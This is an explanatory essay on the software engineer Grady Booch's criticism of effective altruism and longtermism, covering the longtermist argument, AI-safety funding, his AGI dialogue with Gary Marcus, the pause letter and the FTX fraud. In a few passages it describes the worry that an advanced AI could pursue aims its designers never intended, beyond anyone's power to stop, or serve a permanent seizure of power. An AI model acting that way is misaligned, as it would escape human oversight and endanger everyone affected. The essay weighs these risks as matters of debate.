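# Grady Booch on effective altruism, longtermism and the AI-risk community

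## Booch and the movements he criticises

Grady Booch, born in 1955, is an American software engineer who developed the Unified Modeling Language (UML) in the 1990s with Ivar Jacobson and James Rumbaugh. UML is a standard set of diagrams for showing how the parts of a program fit together. Booch trained at the US Air Force Academy and managed ground support for the space shuttle and other projects. From 1981 he was chief scientist of Rational Software, which IBM bought in 2003. Soon afterwards IBM named him a Fellow, a title that IBM (2026) describes as its "pre-eminent technical distinction".

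Booch later worked on both AI and the history of computing. According to OpenUK's short biography, *Grady Booch*, he led IBM's research on embodied cognition (roughly, AI that perceives and acts through a physical body) and served as a trustee of the Computer History Museum. His current title is less clear. He worked at IBM Research until December 2025, and TeamDay's *Grady Booch*, a profile on a news aggregator, now calls him "IBM Fellow Emeritus" but still lists his old post of chief scientist. The emeritus title fits the date of his departure, but the profile is weak evidence for it.

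Booch also posts frequently on Twitter, now X, where he has attacked effective altruism and longtermism as the source of the ideas and money behind worry about AI catastrophe. Effective altruism is a charitable movement, longtermism is a thesis in moral philosophy, and AI risk is a field of research and campaigning. A person can support any one of them and reject the other two.

### Effective altruism

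Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others. It has no single founder. It grew partly out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running digest of grantmakers. It also grew out of Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate a share of their income. MacAskill told Publishers Weekly in *Future People Count* (2022) that he began by giving over 10% of his income to global health charities. He then co-founded 80,000 Hours, which advises students on careers that do the most good.

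Effective altruists in this early period typically estimated how much it cost to save a life. GiveWell's researchers, for instance, put the figure at around $4,000 for insecticide-treated bednets in malarial regions. Donors could use such estimates to compare malaria with any other cause, and some began to ask whether preventing a catastrophe might save more lives per dollar than treating a disease. MacAskill also came to think that improving the lives of future generations was among the best ways to do good, and when the pandemic began in 2020, he spent two years on a book about this idea, *What We Owe the Future*.

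GiveWell partnered with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The partnership grew into Open Philanthropy, which took up AI as one of a dozen causes and changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. A second large EA donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, stopped funding EA when his cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

### The longtermist argument

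Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. The case for it has three steps.

The first is that future people count. MacAskill (2019), in *Longtermism*, explains this with a thought experiment in which everyone in a possible world is moved to a different time and each person's wellbeing stays the same. He holds that the new world is exactly as good as the old one, which rules out giving people less weight merely because they live later. Economists often apply a discount of about 1.5% a year, at which a person living a thousand years from now counts for about one three-millionth of a person today. MacAskill's principle still allows ordinary loyalties, such as a parent saving her own child before two strangers.

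In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate how many people could live in the future. They start from the lifespan of a typical mammalian species, which they round to a million years, or 10,000 centuries. At ten billion lives per century, that makes 10^14, or 100 trillion, future people. This is their most cautious figure, and it assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and that no computer is ever conscious. Their main estimate is 10^24. It is much larger because it is an expected value, an average weighted by probability, and a small chance of settling the galaxy far outweighs everything else in the sum.

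The last step is that people alive now can affect whether those future people exist and how well they live. This is the hardest step to establish, since the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace within decades. Greaves and MacAskill call this worry the "washing-out hypothesis" and accept that it holds for some decisions. They answer that some states of the world persist once they begin. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity would not evolve a second time. An action that changes the odds of extinction therefore has lasting effects.

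A made-up case shows how the steps combine. Suppose that 100 trillion future people are at stake and that some project cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. Multiplying the two gives 100 million lives saved in expectation. Almost certainly the project changes nothing, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that it saves everyone; the 100 million is the average over those outcomes. (Greaves and MacAskill use a reduction a hundred times smaller, one millionth of a percentage point, and so arrive at a million lives.)

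They also put rough prices on real options. The table gives their estimates of lives saved, in expectation, for each $100 spent.

| Use of $100 | Main estimate (10^24 future people) | Low estimate (10^18) | Most cautious estimate (10^14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing health systems for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
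| Safety of superintelligent AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The right-hand column matters most for a reader who distrusts arguments about galaxies. In it, asteroid detection does much worse than bednets, pandemic preparation does slightly worse, and AI safety does 4,000 times better. But the AI row has the weakest support. Greaves and MacAskill assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1%, and that $1 billion, well spent, would reduce that chance by a hundredth of its value. The first figure is deliberately lower than the 1–10% they take from expert opinion. The second is their own judgement, and they acknowledge that "no hard quantitative evidence" exists to guide such estimates.

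### The weak and the strong form

MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in October 2017, at first for the view that long-run effects matter most. He later used it for the milder claim that improving the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time, whereas strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key priority. He made the change partly because he expected the milder claim to win wide support and the stronger one to meet resistance, since even its proponents found it unintuitive.

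The weak and strong forms differ greatly in principle. Someone who accepts the weak form can rank the far future alongside poverty, climate change and animal suffering. Greaves and MacAskill defend the strong form for the most important decisions. Under it, any option that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best for the far future, roughly a century or more from now, and most of its benefit must lie there. They claim that the available long-term benefits are many times larger than the near-term ones, not that the near-term ones are small.

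Greaves and MacAskill concede that that thesis may depend on a controversial way of handling tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. It also conflicts with some moral theories, which deny that many small benefits, spread over many people, can outweigh a great benefit to one person. *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* argues that this conflict is too fundamental to avoid by modifying longtermism. The weak form is less vulnerable to both objections because it doesn't claim that the future outweighs everything else.

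In practice, people who hold either form would often agree on what to do, because the world spends so little on its long-term prospects that both would support spending more. Greaves and MacAskill call this neglect "crucial" to their argument and are unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to improving those prospects.

### Where the groups overlap

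An existential risk is a risk that humanity will go extinct or that its prospects will be permanently ruined, for example by a dictatorship that uses AI to make itself impossible to remove. The AI-risk community consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Many of them are longtermists, but they don't have to be. MacAskill himself pointed out that if the danger this century is high and people can reduce it, the interests of people alive today are reason enough to act.

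The table's assumptions roughly support him. If $1 billion cuts the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion living people by 0.001 percentage points, it saves 80,000 lives in expectation. That is $12,500 per life, about three times the cost with bednets and well within what rich countries pay to save a life through road safety or medicine. If the risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, the cost falls to $1,250, less than with bednets. Both estimates depend on a guess about how much $1 billion can reduce the risk, but neither counts future people.

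Several people and organisations belong to all three movements. MacAskill and Ord helped found EA, and both defend longtermism and write about the danger from AI. 80,000 Hours steers people towards jobs in AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

But worry about AI is older than any of these movements. Greaves and MacAskill trace it to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, in 1951, and I. J. Good, in the 1960s. The more recent figures they list include Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; and the physicist Stephen Hawking. None of these three came to the subject through charity evaluation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known campaigners, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, seven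 years before GiveWell began.

Much of EA has little to do with AI. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures would put $4.5 billion into GiveWell's global health recommendations over three years, including $1 billion in 2026. Longtermists also need not want AI held back. MacAskill notes that the economist Tyler Cowen thinks speeding up economic and technological progress is one of the best things anyone can do for the distant future.

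### Who pays for AI-safety work

In 2021 Greaves and MacAskill wrote that Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation with advanced AI as a key focus, and that it spent under $30 million a year on it. That figure is now badly out of date. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for AI safety, security and building up the field, with over $1 billion expected for 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI-safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend.

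The next table compares that with figures for the other large funders. Coefficient reported its own figures. The rest come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, whose numbers are often estimates and may include some grants twice.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
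| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m | A Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and Wendy Schmidt |

On these numbers, Coefficient, an EA-linked foundation, supplied about 70% of the listed philanthropic funding in 2025 and will still supply most of it in 2026, at somewhat under 60%. The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

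The OpenAI Foundation is the largest new funder from outside EA. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba describes more than $130 million in grants then nearing completion, but only part of that money will go to controlling AI models, because the programme also covers biological defences, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people.

Much more funding may follow. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic did so on 19 November 2026. The company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and its seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Nobody knows yet how much of this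 money will reach AI safety.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that two of the older donors, Tallinn and Moskovitz, are also heavily invested in AI, and asks what would happen to the field's budget if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value.

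## What Booch has said

Web searches do not turn up the text of Booch's posts about effective altruism, longtermism, Sam Bankman-Fried or FTX, so it is unclear whether he objects mainly to the ideas, the people, the money or the influence on policy. His views on AI are much better documented. He has explained at length why he thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as flexible and capable as a human across most tasks, is far off, and what would worry him if it came soon. These views help explain why he might distrust people who warn of an AI catastrophe, though they are not criticisms of effective altruism.

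### The dialogue with Gary Marcus

Booch's fullest statement on AGI is a written conversation with Gary Marcus, a scientist and author. Marcus disagreed with one of Booch's tweets and invited him to discuss it on the record. The events they mention suggest that the conversation took place in early 2023. Both men thought that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lacked common sense and real reasoning and were nowhere near AGI. But Marcus thought AGI would quite possibly arrive this century, while Booch expected it to take "a few generations".

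That gap may be smaller than it sounds. Booch gave no year, but three generations of 25 to 30 years each would put AGI between about 2098 and 2113. He also told Marcus that "the mind is computable", meaning that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does when it thinks, and that people would probably build an artificial mind someday.

Booch expected a long wait partly because of the history of computing, which he studies. He admitted that it had left him "jaded and cynical" about his field's predictions. Norbert Wiener, who coined the term cybernetics, hoped to build intelligence from analog machines. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell hoped to build it from formal logic, and Edward Feigenbaum from the encoded knowledge of experts. By 2023 Booch saw colleagues expecting it from more data and chips. This record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it is weak evidence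 of how much work remains, since a new approach can succeed after earlier ones have failed.

His main argument was about architecture, the way a system's parts fit together. Booch expected "astonishing progress" within a few decades in reasoning and in learning, and he thought researchers might also find ways to give machines long-term memory and some model of themselves. But he thought nobody knew how to assemble these parts into a mind. He had tried it himself with a design called Self, which combined Marvin Minsky's idea of the mind as a society of simple agents with two other theories. He also pointed out that an AI could learn many video games and still be unable to apply those skills to running a shipyard crane or cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Evolution took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to human minds, and he doubted that computer scientists could finish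 the remaining work in decades.

The comparison with evolution is the weakest part of this, because engineers can deliberately search for a design and copy whatever works. Marcus answered with an example from biology. Scientists made little progress on heredity while they believed that genes were made of protein, but progress sped up after Oswald Avery identified DNA as the genetic material in 1944. Others worked out its structure by 1953, and by 1983 Kary Mullis could copy it in a laboratory. Marcus reasoned that even if AGI needed seven more discoveries, at one per decade, it would still arrive within his 75 years.

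Part of the disagreement was about what the two men were predicting. Marcus defined AGI by what a system can do, requiring it to be flexible and general, and about as resourceful and reliable as a person. Booch preferred to avoid the term. He described a spectrum that begins with intelligence, passes through consciousness and ends with sentience and sapience, and he wanted a full synthetic mind to have "mechanisms for subjective experience". A machine that could do almost any human job but felt nothing would therefore be AGI for Marcus and only part of a mind for Booch. When Marcus pressed him on this, Booch replied that they were probably in "almost perfect alignment" about the future and differed over the exact meanings of the words.

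The difference in definitions matters for AI risk because the damage a system can do depends on its abilities. A machine with no feelings could still help someone design a weapon or let a company replace its workforce. Booch's long timeline for a synthetic mind therefore does not imply that dangerous AI is equally far off, and he expected many of the abilities to arrive before such a mind.

### What he would fear

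Booch told Marcus that he would be "delighted" by the technical achievement if he were wrong about the timing, but also "frightened at how humanity would face" an artificial intelligence that appeared within a single generation. He thought people were unprepared for it and governments lacked the wisdom to deal with it. He asked what rights individuals would have in the shadow of the "metacorporation" that would almost certainly have built it, whether people would treat the new minds as slaves, and how much the AI would widen the gap between rich and poor.

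Marcus suggested that a better AI, with values built in directly, might be safer than one that picked them up from whatever text it learned from. Booch agreed but asked whose values they would be, and said that two leaders of the Chinese government would be having a very different conversation. He closed by saying that these matters "cannot be left up to us technologists", who should be only one voice among many.

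Booch disputes when AGI will come more than whether it would be dangerous. The dominant worry in AI-safety research is that an advanced system would pursue aims its designers never intended and that nobody could stop it, whereas Booch was mostly concerned with the people and companies that would own the system, and with how humans would treat it. These worries overlap where a company or state uses AI to take power permanently, which would count as an existential risk even if nobody died. Booch did not describe a risk that severe, and he mentioned collapse only in a joke that if AGI came soon, he and Marcus could share a pizza on the beach and watch the fall of civilisation.

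In 2016, Booch argued in a TED talk against fearing superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He sounded more worried in 2023, but he hadn't necessarily changed his mind. He said he would be frightened if AGI came within a generation, but he didn't expect it to.

### From long timelines to suspected motives

A belief in long timelines can lead a critic to look for hidden motives behind the alarm about AI. Booch did not set out this reasoning to Marcus, and it is only an inference from his position. If AGI is a century away, someone who warns that it could arrive in ten years and kill everyone is badly mistaken. A few people might make that mistake honestly, but when hundreds make it, and many of them earn a living from it, a critic starts to ask what they gain: grants, customers, attention or influence over new laws. A person who expects AGI in ten years has no need to ask,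 because the danger explains the alarm. The two may therefore disagree about whether a $10 million grant to an AI-safety group is prudent or suspicious.

Some of Booch's remarks fit this pattern. He told Marcus that "AGI" and "singularity" (a moment when machine intelligence rapidly grows beyond human control or understanding) were terms "often best used for selling books" or for clickbait, and took a jab at "Ray", presumably the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicts a singularity by 2045. He also complained that corporate interests and current funding had drawn too much money and talent into one kind of AI. But these remarks were aimed at people who promote AI or profit from it. Kurzweil is an optimist, and the companies Booch had in mind were selling language models. Booch was therefore ready to explain talk of AGI by commercial motives, but it is unclear from these remarks whether he would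 say the same of charities that want AI development to slow down.

Long timelines are also a weaker objection to longtermism than they might seem. If a catastrophe came a century later than feared, ten billion more people would have lived first, which is only 0.01% of the future population in Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate. A longtermist would therefore regard the later catastrophe as almost as bad as the earlier one.

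A long delay does weaken the case for acting now. If nobody knows what AGI will look like, research on today's models may be useless by the time AGI arrives, and later generations will be better placed to do the work. This is a serious objection to spending over $1 billion a year on AI safety, and someone can make it without doubting anyone's sincerity. But "a few generations" may be too short to support it fully, since three generations could end before 2100, within the century whose risk Greaves and MacAskill were estimating.

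### Hype, grift and automation

Booch's later comments are shorter and harder to interpret. In a Bluesky post of 13 November 2025 he wrote, "Any sufficiently advanced AI hype is indistinguishable from grift." The line plays on the writer Arthur C. Clarke's remark that sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Booch named no person, company or movement. He might regard predictions of catastrophe as a kind of hype, since they too depend on AI becoming extremely powerful, but the post is too short to tell. His other Bluesky posts between March and November 2025 are mostly about the history of computing, the nature of sentience and the sunsets he photographs, and none mentions EA, longtermism or FTX.

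Three months before the grift post, Booch was a guest on the programming podcast Rock the JVM, in an episode titled *Grady Booch on Software Architecture, Effective Communication, and Computing* (2025). A five-minute chapter titled "AI fear-mongering: then vs. now" is followed by one on computing as a tool for subjugation. Judging by its title, the first chapter seems to compare today's fears with older ones, much like the history of failed predictions that he gave Marcus. But the host may have chosen the title, so it is poor evidence that Booch himself accuses anyone of fear-mongering.

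In February 2026 Booch discussed automation with The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter and podcast. The host introduced the episode by noting that people declare software engineering "dead" every few decades, and suggested that AI might instead bring a new golden age for a different type of software engineering. Booch put the current claims into historical context.

Booch's TED talk was about superintelligence, his Bluesky post about hype, and his interview about the future of software work. None of them was about EA. Someone could agree with him on all three and still give a tenth of their income to the charities that effective altruists recommend.

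### The pause letter

Booch's name also appears among the signatories of a letter that seems to conflict with his criticism. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies refused, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter is one of the best-known campaigns to reduce existential risk from AI, which is a central purpose of the institute and a cause promoted by the movements Booch criticises.

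A name on the list is weaker evidence than a statement from Booch would be. The Future of Life Institute collected signatures through an online form and gives an address for people whose names were added in error. The total is also uncertain, since the institute's page shows 31,810 signatures while an account written two months after the letter put the number at over 50,000. Even a genuine signature doesn't show which parts of a letter the signatory agreed with.

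This letter gave readers many things to agree with. The Future of Life Institute asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation to nonhuman minds, and whether they should let machines spread propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs. It called for new regulators, a way to label AI-generated material, legal liability for harm, public money for technical safety research, and institutions with the resources to cope with economic and political disruption. The letter cited both the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the dangers of large language models. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, the pause would affect only the few developers able to train such large models, not other research or existing products.

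The Future of Life Institute wrote that decisions about such technology "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", which is very close to what Booch had told Marcus shortly before. Booch could have signed for that sentence alone without contradicting anything in the dialogue. Other parts fit his views badly. The institute described a race to build "ever more powerful digital minds", but Booch thought that language models were nowhere near being minds. His signature could therefore be consistent with his other views, but the text can't show why he signed.

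Other early signatories did explain why they signed. In spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked them about their reasons for a course paper, *Why They're Worried* (2023). They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. The contributors included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

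A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter warn about, and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Struckman and Kupiec that he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, of Northeastern University, thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

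They signed mainly to get attention. Some wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious in a race that none of them could safely quit alone. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach governments, because he thought regulators would make a difference rather than a thousand signatures. Vardi valued the letter because in it many technology leaders said publicly for the first time that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

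They worried mostly about AI's effects in the present or near future. They told Struckman and Kupiec about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and people becoming emotionally attached to chatbots. Winfield objected to "bad engineering", by which he meant selling products that their makers did not understand. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, said that a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest countries, a fear much like Booch's about a metacorporation. A minority feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it.

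Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge that their study had an "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias", and it was not peer-reviewed. People who were uneasy about the letter may have been especially keen to explain why they signed it, which would exaggerate the disagreement. Even so, the interviews show that some experts signed without fearing extinction, so Booch's signature does not prove that he shares that fear or that he is being inconsistent. Struckman and Kupiec do not name him among the contributors they thank, but others took part anonymously, so it is impossible to tell whether he was one of them.

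## The criticism tested: money, motives and policy

Other critics of effective altruism (EA) have published their arguments in full, so their case is easier to check than Booch's, though he may not share all of it. The main disputes are whether the FTX fraud discredits EA's ideas, whether fear of AI depends on those ideas or on EA money, and whether that money has distorted public policy.

### FTX

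FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrencies. Between 2019 and 2022, its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, moved billions of dollars of customers' deposits into Alameda Research, a trading firm he had also founded. He spent the money on investments, property, political donations and repaying Alameda's lenders. FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, after customers rushed to withdraw their money.

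In March 2024 a judge in New York sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*, he stole over $8 billion from customers and defrauded investors of more than $1.7 billion and lenders of more than $1.3 billion. An appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). Bankman-Fried had argued that his investments were sound and would have repaid everyone in time. The judges answered that he defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money".

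The FTX Foundation, Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable arm, said in October 2022 that it had given away $140 million, including $90 million through its Future Fund for long-term causes. *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles* (Beaty and Gamboa, 2022) gives a total of $190 million, which includes related nonprofits. That larger total is less than 2.5% of what he took from customers.

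As a student, Bankman-Fried told MacAskill that he wanted to work on animal welfare, and MacAskill suggested that he could do more good by earning a fortune and giving most of it away, according to a New York Times report carried by Khaleej Times. Effective altruists call this "earning to give". After FTX collapsed, Moskovitz, the movement's largest donor, wrote that EA had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's unethical behaviour or given him a convenient excuse for it. MacAskill wrote that he was ashamed if goodwill from his ideas had "laundered fraud".

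EA reasoning could go wrong here. Suppose a trader can secretly bet $1 billion of customers' money with a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it all. The average gain is $200 million, enough to save 40,000 children at $5,000 each. Someone who counts only the average result and ignores the customers would take the bet. Bankman-Fried may have thought this way. His mother wrote in 2020 that he had become a "take-no-prisoners" utilitarian, and his argument on appeal also relied on how things would have turned out. But a defendant will use any argument that might free him, and ordinary greed or panic could explain the same conduct.

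In *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replies that EA does not require anyone to reason like the trader. Its core claim is that helping others is very important and that people should try to do it well, which is compatible with strict rules against lying and stealing. On this view, earning to give is advice about which permissible job to take. His reply answers the charge that EA's principles recommend fraud, but it does not show that the movement impressed those rules on a young man who was keen on maximising.

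Alice Crary, a philosopher at the New School in New York, is one of EA's harshest critics. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she agrees with journalists who fault longtermists for ignoring where their donors' wealth came from, but calls the suspected fraud "a sideshow to the main event". Her main objection is to EA's method, and it would be just as strong if Bankman-Fried had been honest. Effective altruists compare outcomes by adding up wellbeing from a detached point of view. Crary thinks this hides injustices, such as racism, that can only be understood through their history. She also thinks it makes EA comfortable for the rich, because it treats the economic system that made them rich as fixed.

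Chappell answers that if movements for social change do more good than bednets, EA's own principles support funding them. If nobody can show even roughly that they do, he sees no basis for preferring them. Crary would reject that test, since she doubts that the relevant harms can be included in such a calculation. But a donor with $1,000 still has to choose between a malaria charity and a campaign group, and Crary offers no other way to compare them in her article.

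The economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2023) in *In defence of effective altruism*, calls "someone bad asserts p, therefore p is bad" the worst kind of personal argument. It is an example of the genetic fallacy, rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Chappell argues, by comparison, that Hitler's vegetarianism gives nobody a reason to torture animals. Tim Ogden, who chaired GiveWell's board, likewise told Devex that the fraud at FTX was no reason to stop funding bednets. Quiggin defends only the idea of giving poor people what they most need, usually money, and says expressly that he is not defending the movement.

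A fair critic can still ask what FTX shows about the movement's judgement. Tara Mac Aulay, who started Alameda with Bankman-Fried, left in April 2018 with a group of colleagues, partly over risk management and business ethics. Effective altruists were therefore raising alarms years before the collapse, as Crary notes. MacAskill still became an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, which committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, his main organisation, and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised. The Future Fund hoped to give away up to $1 billion in 2022. Beaty and Gamboa report that Nick Beckstead, the foundation's chief executive, told the Associated Press in May of that year that about five people worked there and that it was "a bit shoestring".

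This is good evidence of weak governance. In the leaders' defence, professional investors with far more at stake also missed the fraud, because Bankman-Fried gave them false accounts. But unlike those investors, the leaders had colleagues who had walked out over his ethics.

The FTX failure should lower trust in some of EA's claims more than others. Anyone can check the case for bednets against published trials, but the case for AI safety spending relies much more on personal judgement, such as Greaves and MacAskill's guess about how far $1 billion would reduce the risk. Quiggin allows in a footnote that personal arguments are fair when someone is presenting evidence on a factual question, because listeners need to know whether they are hearing all of it. By that standard, FTX is a reason to want outside checks on EA's estimates of AI risk, but not to think the risk is zero.

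### Whether fear of AI depends on EA

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru trace the fear of AI to a wider set of beliefs. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism (using technology to enhance humans), extropianism and cosmism (settling space and creating new kinds of minds), singularitarianism (expecting superhuman AI fairly soon), rationalism (a community devoted to better reasoning), effective altruism and longtermism. Torres treats these as a single dangerous ideology, a secular religion in which technology builds heaven. *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, by Ozy Brennan, quotes Torres as saying that longtermists would consider it a much worse tragedy if trillions of future people were never born than if eight billion people died, and asking what people who believe that could rule out.

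*How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary, 2026) gives a history that supports part of this account. Nick Bostrom joined an email list of Extropians as a graduate student, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and coined the term "existential risk" in 2002. Yudkowsky, who was on the same list, wrote about "effective altruism" in 2007, four years before the movement took that name. Toby Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. Crary concludes that longtermism came before EA and that EA grew partly out of circles already preoccupied with AI.

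If she is right that the worry about AI came before EA, EA cannot have produced it. Her history does show that many of the people involved knew one another and shared assumptions. Brennan agrees that the TESCREAL label is useful for pointing out such assumptions, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay causes deaths. Torres and Gebru put both men under the same label, so one can infer little from the label about what someone thinks governments should do.

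Torres is also evidence that a person can fear advanced technology without being a longtermist. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has written that a global catastrophe is almost certain if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate.

A simple calculation leads to the same conclusion. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills all eight billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, about as many as died in the Second World War. With Greaves and MacAskill's deliberately low figure of 0.1%, it is still eight million. This calculation counts only people now alive and requires no view about population ethics, transhumanism or the settlement of space. Chappell cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that reducing such risks is probably worth the cost for the sake of living people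 alone.

The calculation assumes the 1%, and the 80 million measures the size of the danger, not how much of it money can remove. Leaving out future people also makes the argument more sensitive to timing than a longtermist's would be. If the danger is a century away, almost everyone now alive will have died of something else first, so the expected toll among them falls close to zero.

Brennan notes that people who fear AI usually forecast advanced AI well before 2100, and that no significant number of them are acting on a one-in-a-billion chance. Brennan therefore thinks the real disagreement with Torres is about facts, because people who believe AI might kill everyone within 30 years will put it ahead of climate change, whatever their philosophy. This seems mostly right. But Brennan also admits that effective altruists struggle to say where they stop following their arguments to extreme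 conclusions, so Torres's question about what they would rule out has no principled answer.

Many people outside EA share the fear. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and company heads, including the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a frequently cited survey of machine-learning researchers, published in 2018, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction if AI reached human-level intelligence. EA donors were then spending a small fraction of what they spend on AI now. This agreement shows that EA money is not needed to explain why someone is worried. It does not prove that the risk is real, because experts in building AI have no record of predicting extinctions, and company heads have reasons to describe their products as powerful.

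Crary doubts the danger itself. She argues that AI could improve itself explosively only if it had agency, which she describes as the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. She sees no reason to expect this of language models. But programs built on these models already plan and carry out long tasks without such reflection, and a system could also do great damage without it.

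One EA-linked foundation still supplies more than half of the listed philanthropic money for AI safety, so without EA the field would have far fewer researchers and campaigners, and they might study different problems. Chappell defends EA's ideas but explicitly leaves aside how reliance on a few billionaires might distort EA organisations.

### Influence on policy

Bankman-Fried is the clearest example of an EA donor who spent heavily on politics. Fortune (2023) reports that his brother Gabriel founded an advocacy group, Guarding Against Pandemics, which raised more than $22 million in 2021, its first year, most of it from Sam. A lawsuit later alleged that Sam had directed at least $35 million to the group, mainly from accounts that mixed customers' money with other funds. He also gave millions to candidates from both parties. However, the group worked on pandemics, so its spending is weak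 evidence about AI policy.

The accusation about AI became prominent in 2023, when journalists reported that EA donors were paying for AI advisers in Washington. Paying advisers buys access to lawmakers, and voters have good reason to want to know about it. But to show that the advisers changed policy, a critic would need to find a rule that officials would have written differently without them. That is hard when AI companies, with their own interests and much larger revenues, are lobbying the same officials.

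Crary objects to this influence even if it never changes a law. She argues that wealthy foundations decide for themselves what counts as good, and that their tax exemptions cost the public money that voters could have directed. In her 2026 talk, she gives the example of the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. Elon Musk gave it $14 million, and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin gave it $650 million in 2021. These are very large sums for a campaigning organisation. But the objection applies equally to foundations that pay for vaccines or universities, so it is an argument for changing the rules on philanthropy in general.

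If the money was meant to slow AI down, it has achieved little so far. No leading company stopped training for the six months the pause letter asked for, and Crary herself observes that Donald Trump's second term brought a shift towards people who want AI to advance faster.

Crary's main accusation in 2026 is almost the reverse, that longtermism helps AI companies. It presents AGI as humanity's most important project, which lets the companies treat building it as philanthropy and play down the harm they do along the way. She points out that the founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, said they wanted to build AGI more safely or for everyone's benefit. Each company then joined the race. Bankman-Fried fits this pattern too, since he invested about $500 million in Anthropic, more than twice what his charities said they had given away.

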